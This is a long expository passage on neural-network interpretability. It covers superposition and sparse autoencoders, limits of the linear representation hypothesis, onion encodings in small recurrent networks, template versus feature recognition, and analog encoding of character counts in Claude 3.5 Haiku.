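*Polysemantic* units, which respond to several unrelated things, can arise without superposition, although researchers often cite them as evidence of it. Each unit in the fruit network responds to both colour and size, even though the layer has two dimensions and only two properties to store. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such units also arise when directions at right angles to one another don't line up with the units' axes. Barez and colleagues still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

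### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only properties that a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large collection of activations. Its first half, the encoder, takes weighted sums of an activation and usually sets negative results to zero. This produces a list of strengths, one for each item in a dictionary that is typically four to eight times as large as the activation. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

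$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the list of strengths and $D$ is the dictionary of directions. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on the strengths, and $\lambda$ determines how much it counts.

With the three arrows, the activation (1, 0) could come from a bruise at strength 1. It could also come from a bruise at strength 2 with a sticker and a stalk at strength 1 each, because the extra amounts cancel out. Both combinations rebuild the activation perfectly, but their strengths add up to 1 and 4 respectively, so the penalty makes training favour the first.

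The penalty also pushes reported strengths below their true values. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, reporting the bruise at 0.9 gives a lower total than reporting it at its true strength of 1, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths, often between 32 and 150.

The finished dictionary is a list of directions without names. To interpret an item, researchers work out what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. Lee and colleagues cite an item in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues increased the item's strength, the model's answers shifted to the topic of the bridge. This is evidence that the model can use the direction, not just that the information is there.

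The method assumes that activations are sums of directions, that few items are active at once, and that a weighted sum followed by a simple cut-off is enough to detect each item. Training does not test these assumptions, because it produces a dictionary for any set of activations. Barez and colleagues note that such methods can find interpretable items even where there is no superposition. A dictionary might also split one property among several items, or approximate a nonlinear encoding with many items that each fit a small part of it.

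### How much a layer can store

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that an activation is a weighted sum of directions. *Linear accessibility* means that a later unit can recover each property's strength with a weighted sum. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility, and the difference affects how many units a layer needs.

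Let $m$ be the number of properties and $k$ the largest number present at once. If the decoder can be nonlinear, classical results from signal processing show that a number of units proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs more units, that roughly $k^2 \log m$ are enough, and that the minimum is not much lower.

The square of $k$ comes from interference. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than $\mu$, then $k$ properties at full strength can disturb a reading by up to $k\mu$, so keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ requires an overlap below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions need about $(\log m)/\mu^2$ dimensions to achieve an overlap of $\mu$, and substituting $\varepsilon/k$ for $\mu$ gives $k^2 (\log m)/\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the number of properties present at once therefore quadruples the number of units needed, but storing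 twice as many properties makes little difference. For a fixed $k$, the number of properties that a layer can store grows exponentially with its size.

Computing with so many properties is harder than storing them, because the next layer has a limited number of units and each takes only one weighted sum. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two earlier constructions for networks that calculate on properties in superposition. With $d$ units, the one by Hänni and colleagues handles about $d^{1.5}$ properties at each step, and the one by Adler and Shavit handles close to $d^2$. Neither number grows exponentially with $d$. For a layer of 10,000 units, they are about a million and a hundred million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

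Garg and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that the arrow that writes a property and the arrow that reads it can be almost at right angles. Suppose a network writes a bruise as (1, 0) and a sticker as (1, 0.1), two arrows less than six degrees apart. It reads the bruise with (1, −10) and the sticker with (0, 10). A fruit with both has the activation (2, 0.1), and the readings are 2 − 1 = 1 for the bruise and 0 + 1 = 1 for the sticker. When only one is present, its reading is 1 and the other's is 0. For each property, the writing arrow and the reading arrow are about 84 degrees apart.

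This is one way an accurate probe can be a poor guide to intervention. A probe finds an arrow for reading a property. Moving an activation by (0.01, −0.1), along the probe's arrow for the bruise, raises the bruise reading by 1.01 but also lowers the sticker reading by 1. Moving the activation along the writing arrow, (1, 0), changes only the bruise reading.

This arrangement magnifies errors. The reading arrows are about ten times as long as the writing arrows, so an error of 0.1 in the second unit changes both readings by 1. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the arrows have a length close to 1, each property's writing and reading arrows must be nearly the same. Sparse autoencoders learn the two separately, as decoder and encoder weights, and in practice they differ. Garg and colleagues say this has confused researchers about which is the "true" direction, when the two have different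 functions.

### Whether one format would replace the older distinctions

If the strong form is right, researchers could arguably drop the distinctions that cognitive scientists drew. Psychologists argued about pictures and propositions because they didn't know which codes the mind uses, but a network would have only one. The strength of a direction can vary smoothly or be either on or off, so whether a representation is analog would depend on which strengths occur, and analog representations would not need a separate kind of vehicle. Similarly, the weights of a reading unit are a stored pattern to compare with the activation, like a template, but they also test for one property that many inputs share. On this view, researchers need a good list of directions and have little use for a theory of formats.

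But representations can share a format at one level and differ in format at another. Every file on a computer is a string of bits, but a photograph and a spreadsheet make different operations easy. Adding vectors also gives the same result in any order, so a network needs something more to record which word came first or which object is red. Even where linear probes succeed, the encoding may be curved. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) describes a logarithmic code for numbers that is close enough to linear over short ranges for probes to work. Cognitive science's distinctions could therefore still apply even if directions are the basic units, which is also disputed.

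### Smith's objection

Smith accepted the weak form but argued against what he called the strong feature hypothesis, which combines the strong form with the assumption that people can understand each direction's meaning on its own. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of directions would explain a whole network, and researchers could hope to check a model for danger by reading the entries.

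One problem is that some parts of a calculation serve a purpose without representing anything in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network might have a direction that works the same way. Researchers who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to work out its purpose. This counts against the assumption about meaning, but the network could still encode the counter as a direction.

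Smith's deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something *tacitly*, without any part of it standing for what it knows. A chess program may choose a move because a search through a huge number of positions favoured it. The program stores the result of the search but may not store the reason the move is better anywhere. Not all knowledge can be stored as rules, either. A program that looks up the rule for moving a knight must then apply it, and if applying a rule always required another stored rule, the program would never move.

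This is a good argument against treating a catalogue of directions as a complete explanation. It is weaker against the strong form as a claim about activations alone, since a defender can say that the tacit knowledge is in the weights. Defenders can also say that some directions mean nothing to humans. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a failure to find meaningful directions would no longer count against it. Better evidence against the hypothesis would be a structure that clearly has a function in the network but can't be separated into directions.

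### Onion encodings

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found such a structure in small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single activation after each. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, they trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. The activation after the last input token has to hold the whole sequence. Networks with between 48 and 1,024 units all learned the task, repeating at least 95% of sequences exactly.

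The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions. They used distributed alignment search to look for these directions, swapped their values between sequences, and checked whether the network then repeated the intended mixture. This worked for the largest networks but not for the small ones. The small networks also didn't have separate directions for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

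They then noticed that the small networks gradually let in less of each new token. This suggested that a token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and that its position determines how long the arrow is. In a simplified version with two tokens, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)$$

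The first number is larger, so the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), where the second number is larger, so the next token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third token is A again. The network peels off one layer at a time by feeding each token it produces back in as input, which is why Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion* representation.

No direction isolates the second token. Changing it from A to B moves the activation by (−0.1, 0.1), while changing the first token from A to B moves it by (−1, 1), which is ten times as far in the same direction. Any weighted sum of the two coordinates that changes with the second token therefore changes ten times as much with the first.

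To test this explanation, the researchers learned an arrow for each token and a scale for each position. They replaced a token by subtracting its scaled arrow and adding the new one. These are the shares of edits after which the network repeated the intended sequence:

| Encoding assumed by the edit | 64 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 18% | 100% |
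| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Onion layers | 87% | 91% | 94% |

A version of the onion edit with the main scaling terms fixed worked only 21% of the time in the networks with 64 units. Probes for decoding the whole sequence at once, including nonlinear ones, also failed on these networks. The onion edit also worked on the large networks, even though they have separate directions for each position, so its success alone can't show which format a network uses. The evidence for onions in the small networks is that the onion edit works on them and the linear edits don't.

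Lack of space probably explains the difference. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, but a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 directions at right angles to each other. Superposition would also be difficult, because up to nine combinations are present at once and the number of units needed grows with the square of that number. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, one for each token.

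### How defenders can respond

Many of the reasons for treating onions as an exception come from Csordás and colleagues themselves. They found these encodings only in small networks, while larger ones used directions, as the linear representation hypothesis would predict. Onions also suit a task that reads a sequence in order, and can't serve as a general memory from which a network retrieves any item at any time. Csordás and colleagues did not look for them in transformers. But a large language model also has to fit an enormous number of properties into a limited activation, so it may face similar pressure to compress them.

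Another response is to loosen the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues' version included the claim that each feature (meaning a unit of activations) has one dimension. Joshua Engels and colleagues then found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. Chris Olah replied that having one dimension was never the important part, and that the hypothesis depends on whether features are directions in the mathematical sense. This looser version is compatible with the circle but not with the onion, whose layers share the same directions. Olah accepted that if representations weren't linear in his sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" on many questions.

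No such case can refute the weak form, because a defender can always say that the property wasn't one of the "some" that networks encode as directions. Lee and colleagues see this as a fault, and doubt that such a claim deserves to be called a scientific hypothesis.

### The hypothesis in 2026

Few researchers now defend the strong form as a general truth. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "a useful approximation that holds in some settings", not a universal law. Lee and colleagues list exceptions, including spirals that represent the numbers in addition problems. Merullo and colleagues could use a linear map of the activations to get from a country to its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive. Linear maps tended to work for pairs that often appear together in the training data.

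Attempts to control models with directions have had similarly mixed results. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) added a single direction to the activations of a Llama 2 chat model in tests of 36 kinds of behaviour. The effects were more reliable when the pairs of examples used to find the direction differed in a consistent way. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when one direction poorly approximates how the model encodes the behaviour.

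Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with claims that can fail. Each claim should specify a model, a place in the model, a property and a set of inputs. The network has *formed* a linear representation of the property $y(x)$ if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ make the average error small enough:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ell\left(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \leq \varepsilon$$

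Here $\ell$ measures the error on one input and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, chosen in advance. The network *uses* the representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output in the expected way. For the four photographs of fruit, redness meets the first condition and size meets both.

Existing proofs that training encourages linear encoding apply to a language model's last layer, just before it outputs a word. Most experiments, however, find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why. A paper that cites those proofs to justify using a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer is relying on a result about a different part of the model.

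## Whether networks match templates or combine features

If an activation is a sum of directions for separate properties, a network could recognise an apple by checking for redness, roundness and a stalk. Psychologists would call this recognition by features, rather than by matching the whole apple against a stored template. The two theories predict different mistakes in people. It is less clear that they describe different things in a network, because every unit compares its input with a stored pattern of weights.

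### Templates, features and prototypes

A bank's machine can read account numbers with templates. It stores a picture of each digit, compares each picture with the printed digit and chooses the one with the greatest overlap. This works as long as the digits always have the same typeface, size and position. People can read letters that vary in all three.

A grid of nine squares is enough to show the problem. Let 1 stand for a filled square and 0 for an empty one, and suppose that a system stores these templates for a narrow L and a T:

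$$
\text{L} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad
\text{T} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

A second system looks for three features anywhere in the grid. They are a vertical stroke (three filled squares in a column), a horizontal stroke (three in a row) and an elbow (a two-by-two patch with only its top right square empty). The L has a vertical stroke and an elbow, and the T has a vertical and a horizontal stroke. Both systems then receive an L moved one square to the right, an L turned on its side and a 4:

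$$
\text{moved L} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad
\text{turned L} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad
4 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\1&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

| Input | Squares shared with the L template (of 4) | Squares shared with the T template (of 5) | Features of an L (of 2) | Features of a T (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Moved L | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
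| Turned L | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The template system classifies the moved L as a T, while the feature system classifies it correctly. Sliding each template across the grid and keeping the best score would fix this error. But other changes would still need separate templates. Storing 26 letters in ten sizes, at 36 angles and in 20 typefaces would take 187,200 templates, and nobody thinks readers have learned that many.

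Features have limits too. Turning the L makes its vertical stroke horizontal and removes the elbow, so the feature system also classifies it as a "T". The 4 has every feature of both letters. Subtracting points for extra features wouldn't solve this, because an L with a foot one square longer has the same three features as the 4. The two differ only in how their parts are arranged, which a list of features leaves out.

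The best-known feature theory is the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge's *Pandemonium* (1959), which describes pattern recognition as the work of shouting demons. An image demon records the input. Each feature demon looks for one feature, such as a curve, and shouts if it finds it. Each cognitive demon represents one letter and shouts louder the more of that letter's features it hears. A decision demon then picks the loudest. The model learns by changing how much each feature counts towards each letter. Selfridge intended it for patterns that nobody can adequately specify in advance. He also argued that a collection of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all affect one another.

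The theory predicts that people will mistake an R for a P more often than for a Z, because R and P share a vertical stroke and a closed curve. When psychologists showed people letters that were hard to see, the errors mostly followed this pattern, although some may have been guesses. Physiologists also found cells in cats' brains that respond to lines of a particular length and orientation, much as a feature demon would.

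Prototype theories are a middle case. A prototype is an average of the members of a category, and an input doesn't have to match it exactly. If a system has seen an L with a short foot and another with a long foot, the bottom right square of its prototype has the value 0.5, and both letters match it well. Psychologists tested this idea with random patterns of nine dots, which they distorted by moving each dot a little. After learning to sort the distorted patterns, people sometimes classified the original more accurately than the patterns they had studied. They may have stored an average, or remembered individual patterns and compared the original with all of them.

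A prototype is still a whole pattern, though, so it matches shifted shapes poorly. Averaging the L and the moved L gives a blurred pattern whose overlap with each of them is 2.5, the same as its overlap with the T.

### A unit as both template and feature detector

Suppose a network's first layer has a unit whose nine weights are the numbers in the L grid. Its weighted sums are 4 for the L, 1 for the moved L and 2 for the digit 4. These match the template scores in the table, so the unit is a template matcher. But a unit in the next layer that responds to the word "LOT" would use this output as evidence for one of the word's parts, which makes the L a feature for that unit.

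The elbow shows the same thing on a smaller scale. A unit can detect it by giving the top right square of a two-by-two patch a weight of −1 and the other three a weight of 1, subtracting 2.5 from the sum and replacing negative results with zero. An elbow gives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while a completely filled patch gives 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which becomes zero. The weights are a template for the elbow, which is itself a feature of the L.

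A *convolutional* layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks*, say that engineers have used convolution for decades in template matching and that it extracts local features. Both descriptions are right, because they refer to the same calculation.

Balestriero and Baraniuk go on to interpret whole networks as template matchers. Their argument applies to networks built from *piecewise linear* steps, which are linear within each of several ranges. Replacing negative sums with zero is such a step, since it multiplies a positive sum by 1 and a negative sum by 0. Once the input has determined which units are above zero, everything else is weighted sums and constants. For a network with one layer of such units before the output, this gives

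$$f(x) = W_2\,Q[x]\,(W_1x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the two layers, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their constants, and $Q[x]$ keeps the sums that are above zero for the input $x$ and removes the rest. Multiplying this out gives

$$f(x) = A[x]\,x + b[x], \qquad A[x] = W_2\,Q[x]\,W_1, \qquad b[x] = W_2\,Q[x]\,b_1 + b_2.$$

The network's output is thus the overlap between the input and a template $A[x]$, plus a constant, but the template depends on the input. Adding layers makes $A[x]$ a longer product but doesn't change the output's form.

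Now suppose that a small network applies the elbow detector at all four positions in the letter grid and adds the outputs. For the L, only the detector at the bottom left is above zero. For the moved L, only the one at the bottom right is. The two templates are

$$
A[\text{L}] = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&-1&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad
A[\text{moved L}] = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&-1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}
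$$

and the constant is −2.5 both times, so the output is 0.5 for both letters. The template has moved with the letter, although the network stores neither of these grids. It stores four weights, which it reuses at each position. A psychologist would say that it detects a feature wherever the feature occurs, and the formula describes this as choosing a suitable template.

This is why the result can't show that networks recognise things by template in the psychologists' sense. The result holds for every network of this kind, whatever the network has learned, including one with random weights. The objection about storage doesn't apply either. A network with 30 such units has more than a billion possible combinations of units above and below zero, each with its own $A[x]$, but it computes these templates from a small number of weights. The formula can still show which parts of a particular input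 the output depends on. It isn't exact for transformers, because attention multiplies activations by one another.

A network's response to changes in its input is more informative. If it has stored only a template of the whole, researchers shouldn't be able to disable its response to one part while leaving its response to the others intact, and it should fail when familiar parts occur in an unfamiliar combination. If it has only a list of features, its output should stay the same when the parts are rearranged. Researchers have tested each of these predictions.

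### Removing one part of a rule

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. In one task, three of the images showed two shapes that touched, with one inside the other, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by learning separate tests for "inside" and "touching" and combining the results. It could instead learn a template for the whole arrangement, with no way to check either condition alone.

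The researchers trained each network on the combined rule and then froze its weights. They searched for a small subset of the weights, a *subnetwork*, that could find the odd one out by "inside" alone. They tested the subnetwork on sets in which the odd image broke only the "inside" condition and on sets in which it broke only the "touching" condition. A separate test for "inside" should do well on the first kind and close to chance (25%) on the second. Finally, they removed the subnetwork from the full network. This should mainly harm judgements about "inside" if the network had separate tests, but harm judgements about both conditions equally if it had a single template.

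They also trained networks on rules about the number of shapes, and trained BERT-Small, a language model with four layers, on rules of grammar. One of these requires a subject and its verb to agree, as in "the novel is new". The subnetworks all did better on their own condition than on the other. Removing them gave more varied results for BERT-Small and ResNet50, a common convolutional network:

| Network | Combined rule | Conditions that removal harmed selectively |
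|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Inside, and the right number of shapes | Both |
| ResNet50 | Touching, and the right number of shapes | Touching only |
| ResNet50 | Inside and touching | Neither |
| BERT-Small | Subject and verb agree | Subject only |
| BERT-Small | Pronoun agrees with the noun it refers to | Both |

The table counts only statistically significant effects. In a wider version of ResNet50, only "touching" had a significant effect. A vision transformer never learned any of the image tasks well enough to be tested.

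Some of these networks had more than a template for the whole rule. A single template can't explain why removing some weights from ResNet50 harmed its judgements about "inside" more than its judgements about number, while removing others did the opposite. But the search for subnetworks favoured this kind of result, because Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings for each network and condition and kept the one for which removal best separated the two conditions on a validation set. This makes the comparison with random networks important. Three of the six results for ResNet50 were no different from those for networks with random weights, and in those three cases removal had no significant selective effect.

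Pretraining BERT-Small on ordinary text made the separation more consistent, but pretraining ResNet50 on images made no clear difference. The method can find only the conditions that researchers think of in advance. Even a separate test for "inside" might work only as part of the rule that the network learned. Lepori and colleagues discuss earlier work in which subnetworks that solved one portion of a dataset often failed on others, which suggests that networks may have separate parts without being able to recombine them freely.

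### New combinations of familiar parts

Researchers usually check for recombination by leaving some combinations out of the training data and then testing the network on them. Lepori and colleagues argue that failing such a test doesn't prove that a system lacks separate parts. A program that handles colour and shape separately might still call a blue circle red if it had learned that blue things are very rare.

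Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, make the opposite point, that passing the test doesn't prove that a system has such parts. Their networks received a picture of a coloured shape on a black background and an instruction to move it left or up by six pixels. They had to produce the resulting picture. Two colours, two shapes and two movements make eight combinations:

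| Use | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Training | red square up, blue square up, red cross up, red square left |
| Test, one step from training | blue cross up, blue square left, red cross left |
| Test, two steps from training | blue cross left |

The networks saw both colours, both shapes and both movements in training, so a system that had learned them separately should be able to handle a blue cross moving left. The researchers counted a picture as correct only if every pixel was right.

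On the combinations one step from training, a transformer got about 40% of the pictures right, while a convolutional network and a simpler network got no more than 10%. Nearly all of the convolutional network's errors on these combinations showed the right object in the wrong place. In its training data, blue squares moved only up, and it seemed to have learned the movement together with the object. A network designed to separate a scene into objects got only 1.3% right, but it also got only about three quarters of the familiar combinations right. None of the four networks produced a correct picture of a blue cross moving left.

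A fifth network, which the researchers designed themselves, got every picture right in both tests. It produces a picture by copying pixels from the input, so anyone can check where each pixel came from. All the pixels in an output row have to come from the same input row, and the same applies to columns, which makes it easy for the network to move a shape left or up. The researchers looked at what it copied and found that it moved whole rows and columns, including the black background, and did not pick out the shape.

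Copying rows and columns helped little when the task was to rotate shapes by 90 or 180 degrees. This network and the other five in the study all failed to generalise meaningfully. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that this network succeeded at moving shapes because of the restriction they had built in, and that it had not learned reusable concepts.

I would put it a little differently: no, the network did reuse something, namely a movement that works for any shape or colour.

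The network can apply that movement to a blue cross because the movement doesn't depend on what is in the picture, just as a photocopier can copy a letter it has never copied before. Training didn't penalize the network for moving the background too, since one black pixel looks the same as another. The accuracy score could not show that the network doesn't treat objects separately from the background.

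The networks in the study were small, with four to six million weights in the main comparison, and the researchers did little tuning. The results are therefore weak evidence about recombination in larger networks, but they do show that a perfect score on new combinations can come from a shortcut.

### Rearranging the parts

A list of features stays the same when the parts are rearranged, so a network that relies on such a list should confuse objects made of the same parts in different arrangements. Many image classifiers seem to rely heavily on local detail. In a 2018 test, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People chose the shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet50 chose the texture 70–80% of the time.

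That test measures a preference between shape and texture, so a network can improve its score by getting worse at texture without getting better at shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

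The researchers made a pair using a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model predicted how to make the picture more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. Combining the two predictions gradually produced patches that formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

The test used 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine kinds of animal, and a network scored a point only if it recognised both pictures in a pair. Random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. A system that used only an unordered list of the patches would score zero, because it would have to give the same answer to both pictures.

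Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. These four show how little the score depends on accuracy with ordinary photographs, here from the standard ImageNet collection:

| Network | Ordinary photographs right | Anagram pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, which sees only windows of up to 33 pixels | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| Vision transformer trained on labelled photographs | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |
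| DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |

BagNet comes close to the pure feature list. It recognises most photographs from small fragments, but almost never gets both pictures in a pair right. Its windows can cover the joins between patches, so its low score also suggests that the joins don't reveal the answer. The best networks approached the scores of people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

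Training methods that make networks rely more on shape than texture barely improved their anagram scores. But the networks in the table differ in training data as well as training method, so the comparison can't show exactly why SigLIP and DINOv2 scored higher.

Further experiments looked at how the successful networks did it. A vision transformer divides a picture into small patches and uses attention to combine information from them. DINOv2's anagram score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one of its middle layers to patches no more than one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they allowed attention only to patches farther away. The vision transformer trained on labels depended less on distant patches.

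The researchers also compared activations for pictures made of the same pieces and pictures of the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained with text, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar activations. Past the middle of the network, showing the same animal began to make activations more similar, and by the last layers sharing pieces had no effect on similarity. In ResNet50, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar activations throughout the network.

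High scores on this test rule out an unordered list of features, but they don't rule out templates. A stored outline of a wolf would also distinguish the wolf from the elephant, just as the L template distinguishes an L with a long foot from a 4. The pictures were new, so the networks can't have stored those exact images, but they could have learned something like a prototype. Doshi and colleagues describe the best networks as encoding relationships between parts, but their test shows only that the arrangement affects the answer, not that a network represents one part as being above another. They also say the test does not directly measure whether networks build objects from parts.

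### What survives of the distinction

The distinction between matching templates and combining features doesn't sort units into two kinds, because a unit that matches a template can supply a feature to the next layer. It doesn't sort whole networks either. EVA-CLIP's early layers respond mainly to the pieces of a picture and its late layers mainly to the whole animal, so neither label fits the whole network.

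The psychological theories also grouped properties that can occur separately. A template was supposed to be sensitive to arrangement and bad at new combinations, and a list of features was supposed to be the reverse. But the network that copied rows and columns handled new combinations without separating objects from their background, and the anagram scores show how sensitive a network is to arrangement, but not whether it has reusable parts. Evidence for one of these properties is therefore weak evidence for the others.

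The question worth keeping is whether a network reuses components, with the same component doing the same job in different wholes. If a network uses one test for "inside" in many rules, correcting that test should correct all of them, whereas a network with a separate template for each rule would need a separate correction for each. Researchers could check for reuse by locating the component while the network applies one rule, then removing or editing it while the network applies another. Lepori and colleagues tested removal only within the rule each network had learned, and they leave open how having separate parts relates to success on new combinations.

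## Whether networks encode quantities in analog or discrete form

Many properties come in amounts, such as the size of a fruit, the year a song came out or the number of characters on a line of text. A network could encode an amount in analog form, with a magnitude that rises and falls with it, as a thermometer does, or in discrete form, with separate symbols, as a printed number does. The difference affects how someone would edit the network. To make an estimate slightly larger, they can shift an activation slightly if the encoding is analog, but they have to replace one symbol with another if it is discrete.

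### Three definitions of "analog"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined analog representation by *density*. Marks are dense if, between any two that stand for different numbers, there could always be another that stands for a number in between. In a thermometer, between the mercury heights for 20.0 and 20.1 degrees there is one for 20.05, and so on without end, so no measurement can determine exactly which temperature the column stands for. Digits differ because small changes in their shape, such as a slight smudge on a 7, don't change which number they stand for.

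David Lewis gave a counterexample in *Analog and Digital* (1971), a machine that multiplies two numbers by letting fluid run from one container to another. The fluid runs at a rate proportional to one number for a time proportional to the other, and the amount that collects represents the product. The machine could also use one-gram metal pellets instead of fluid, so that three pellets a second for four seconds would leave twelve grams. No pile could weigh 11.5 grams, so the marks would no longer be dense, but the machine would still multiply in the same way and Lewis still counts it as analog.

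Lewis calls a representation of a number analog only if the physical magnitude that represents it is primitive, or nearly so, in the language of physics. Without this requirement, the digits inside a computer would count as analog, because they are physical too. Weight and voltage qualify. The number that eight separate voltages represent in binary is also a magnitude of the circuit, but it doesn't qualify because it has to be built up from simpler magnitudes in a complicated way.

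The philosopher Corey Maley also rejects density. In *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete* (2009), he argued that a contrast between smooth and stepwise variation doesn't fit how cognitive scientists use "analog" and "digital". His later *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020) cites historical analog computers that worked in discrete steps. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science describes a part of one that had rotating hands, like a clock's, which opened and closed a circuit to produce a value that changed in jumps. For Maley, a representation is analog if its magnitude varies with the quantity it represents, whether smoothly or in steps. An analog computer can represent twenty-nine as 29 volts and add two numbers by adding two voltages, whereas a digital computer has to add them digit by digit.

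### Why continuous numbers are not enough

Activations consist of numbers like 0.8 and 0.55, so it is tempting to call everything inside a network analog. But a network can use such numbers in very different ways. Here are three invented encodings of the numbers from 0 to 99:

| Encoding | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | (0.19) | (0.20) | (0.21) |
| One unit for each digit | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.0) | (0.2, 0.1) |
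| One unit for each number | only unit 19 is on | only unit 20 is on | only unit 21 is on |

Only the first encoding is analog in Maley's sense, because the unit's value rises by 0.01 each time the number rises by one. In the second, the last unit drops from 0.9 to zero when the number goes from 19 to 20, and in the third, nothing increases with the number. The units in all three could also take values between the ones used, but that doesn't give those values a meaning.

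A computer stores each activation as a string of bits, which is a digital representation on all three definitions. So the question of whether a network's encoding is analog or discrete only makes sense one level up, where the network multiplies activations by weights and adds the results. At that level, the strength of a unit or direction can have the same role as voltage in Maley's example.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of a line

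Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, so a language model learning to predict such text has to predict where the lines end. People can see when they are running out of room, but a language model receives only a series of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token has.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to break lines in fixed-width text. One of their prompts has lines of up to 50 characters and ends with the 42-character line "element with atomic number 13, also called". Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46. The researchers also wrapped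 ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model was predicting the breaks with high probability at every width.

To find out how the model counts characters, researchers searched a dictionary of ten million features (in the interpretability sense), which a relative of the sparse autoencoder had learned from the model's activations. Ten of these features respond to the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two of the ten are active. The features for higher counts cover wider ranges. Together, the ten features *tile* the range of counts, much as place cells in a mouse's brain tile a track, with each cell active on its own stretch.

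The overlap suggested that the features might be approximating something smooth. To check, the researchers averaged the activations after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150. The six directions in which the resulting 150 points differ most account for 95% of the variance. In this six-dimensional space, the points form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. Combining just the ten features reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

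Several attention heads build the curve together. A head in the first layer roughly estimates the number of characters in the line so far by counting about four for each token since the last line break, and corrects the estimate if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Heads in the second layer make the curve more precise.

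### What the linear probe missed

Gurnee and colleagues report that a linear probe applied after the model's first layers predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so it accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count. Someone who had not yet found the curve could take this as strong evidence that the model encodes the count along a single direction.

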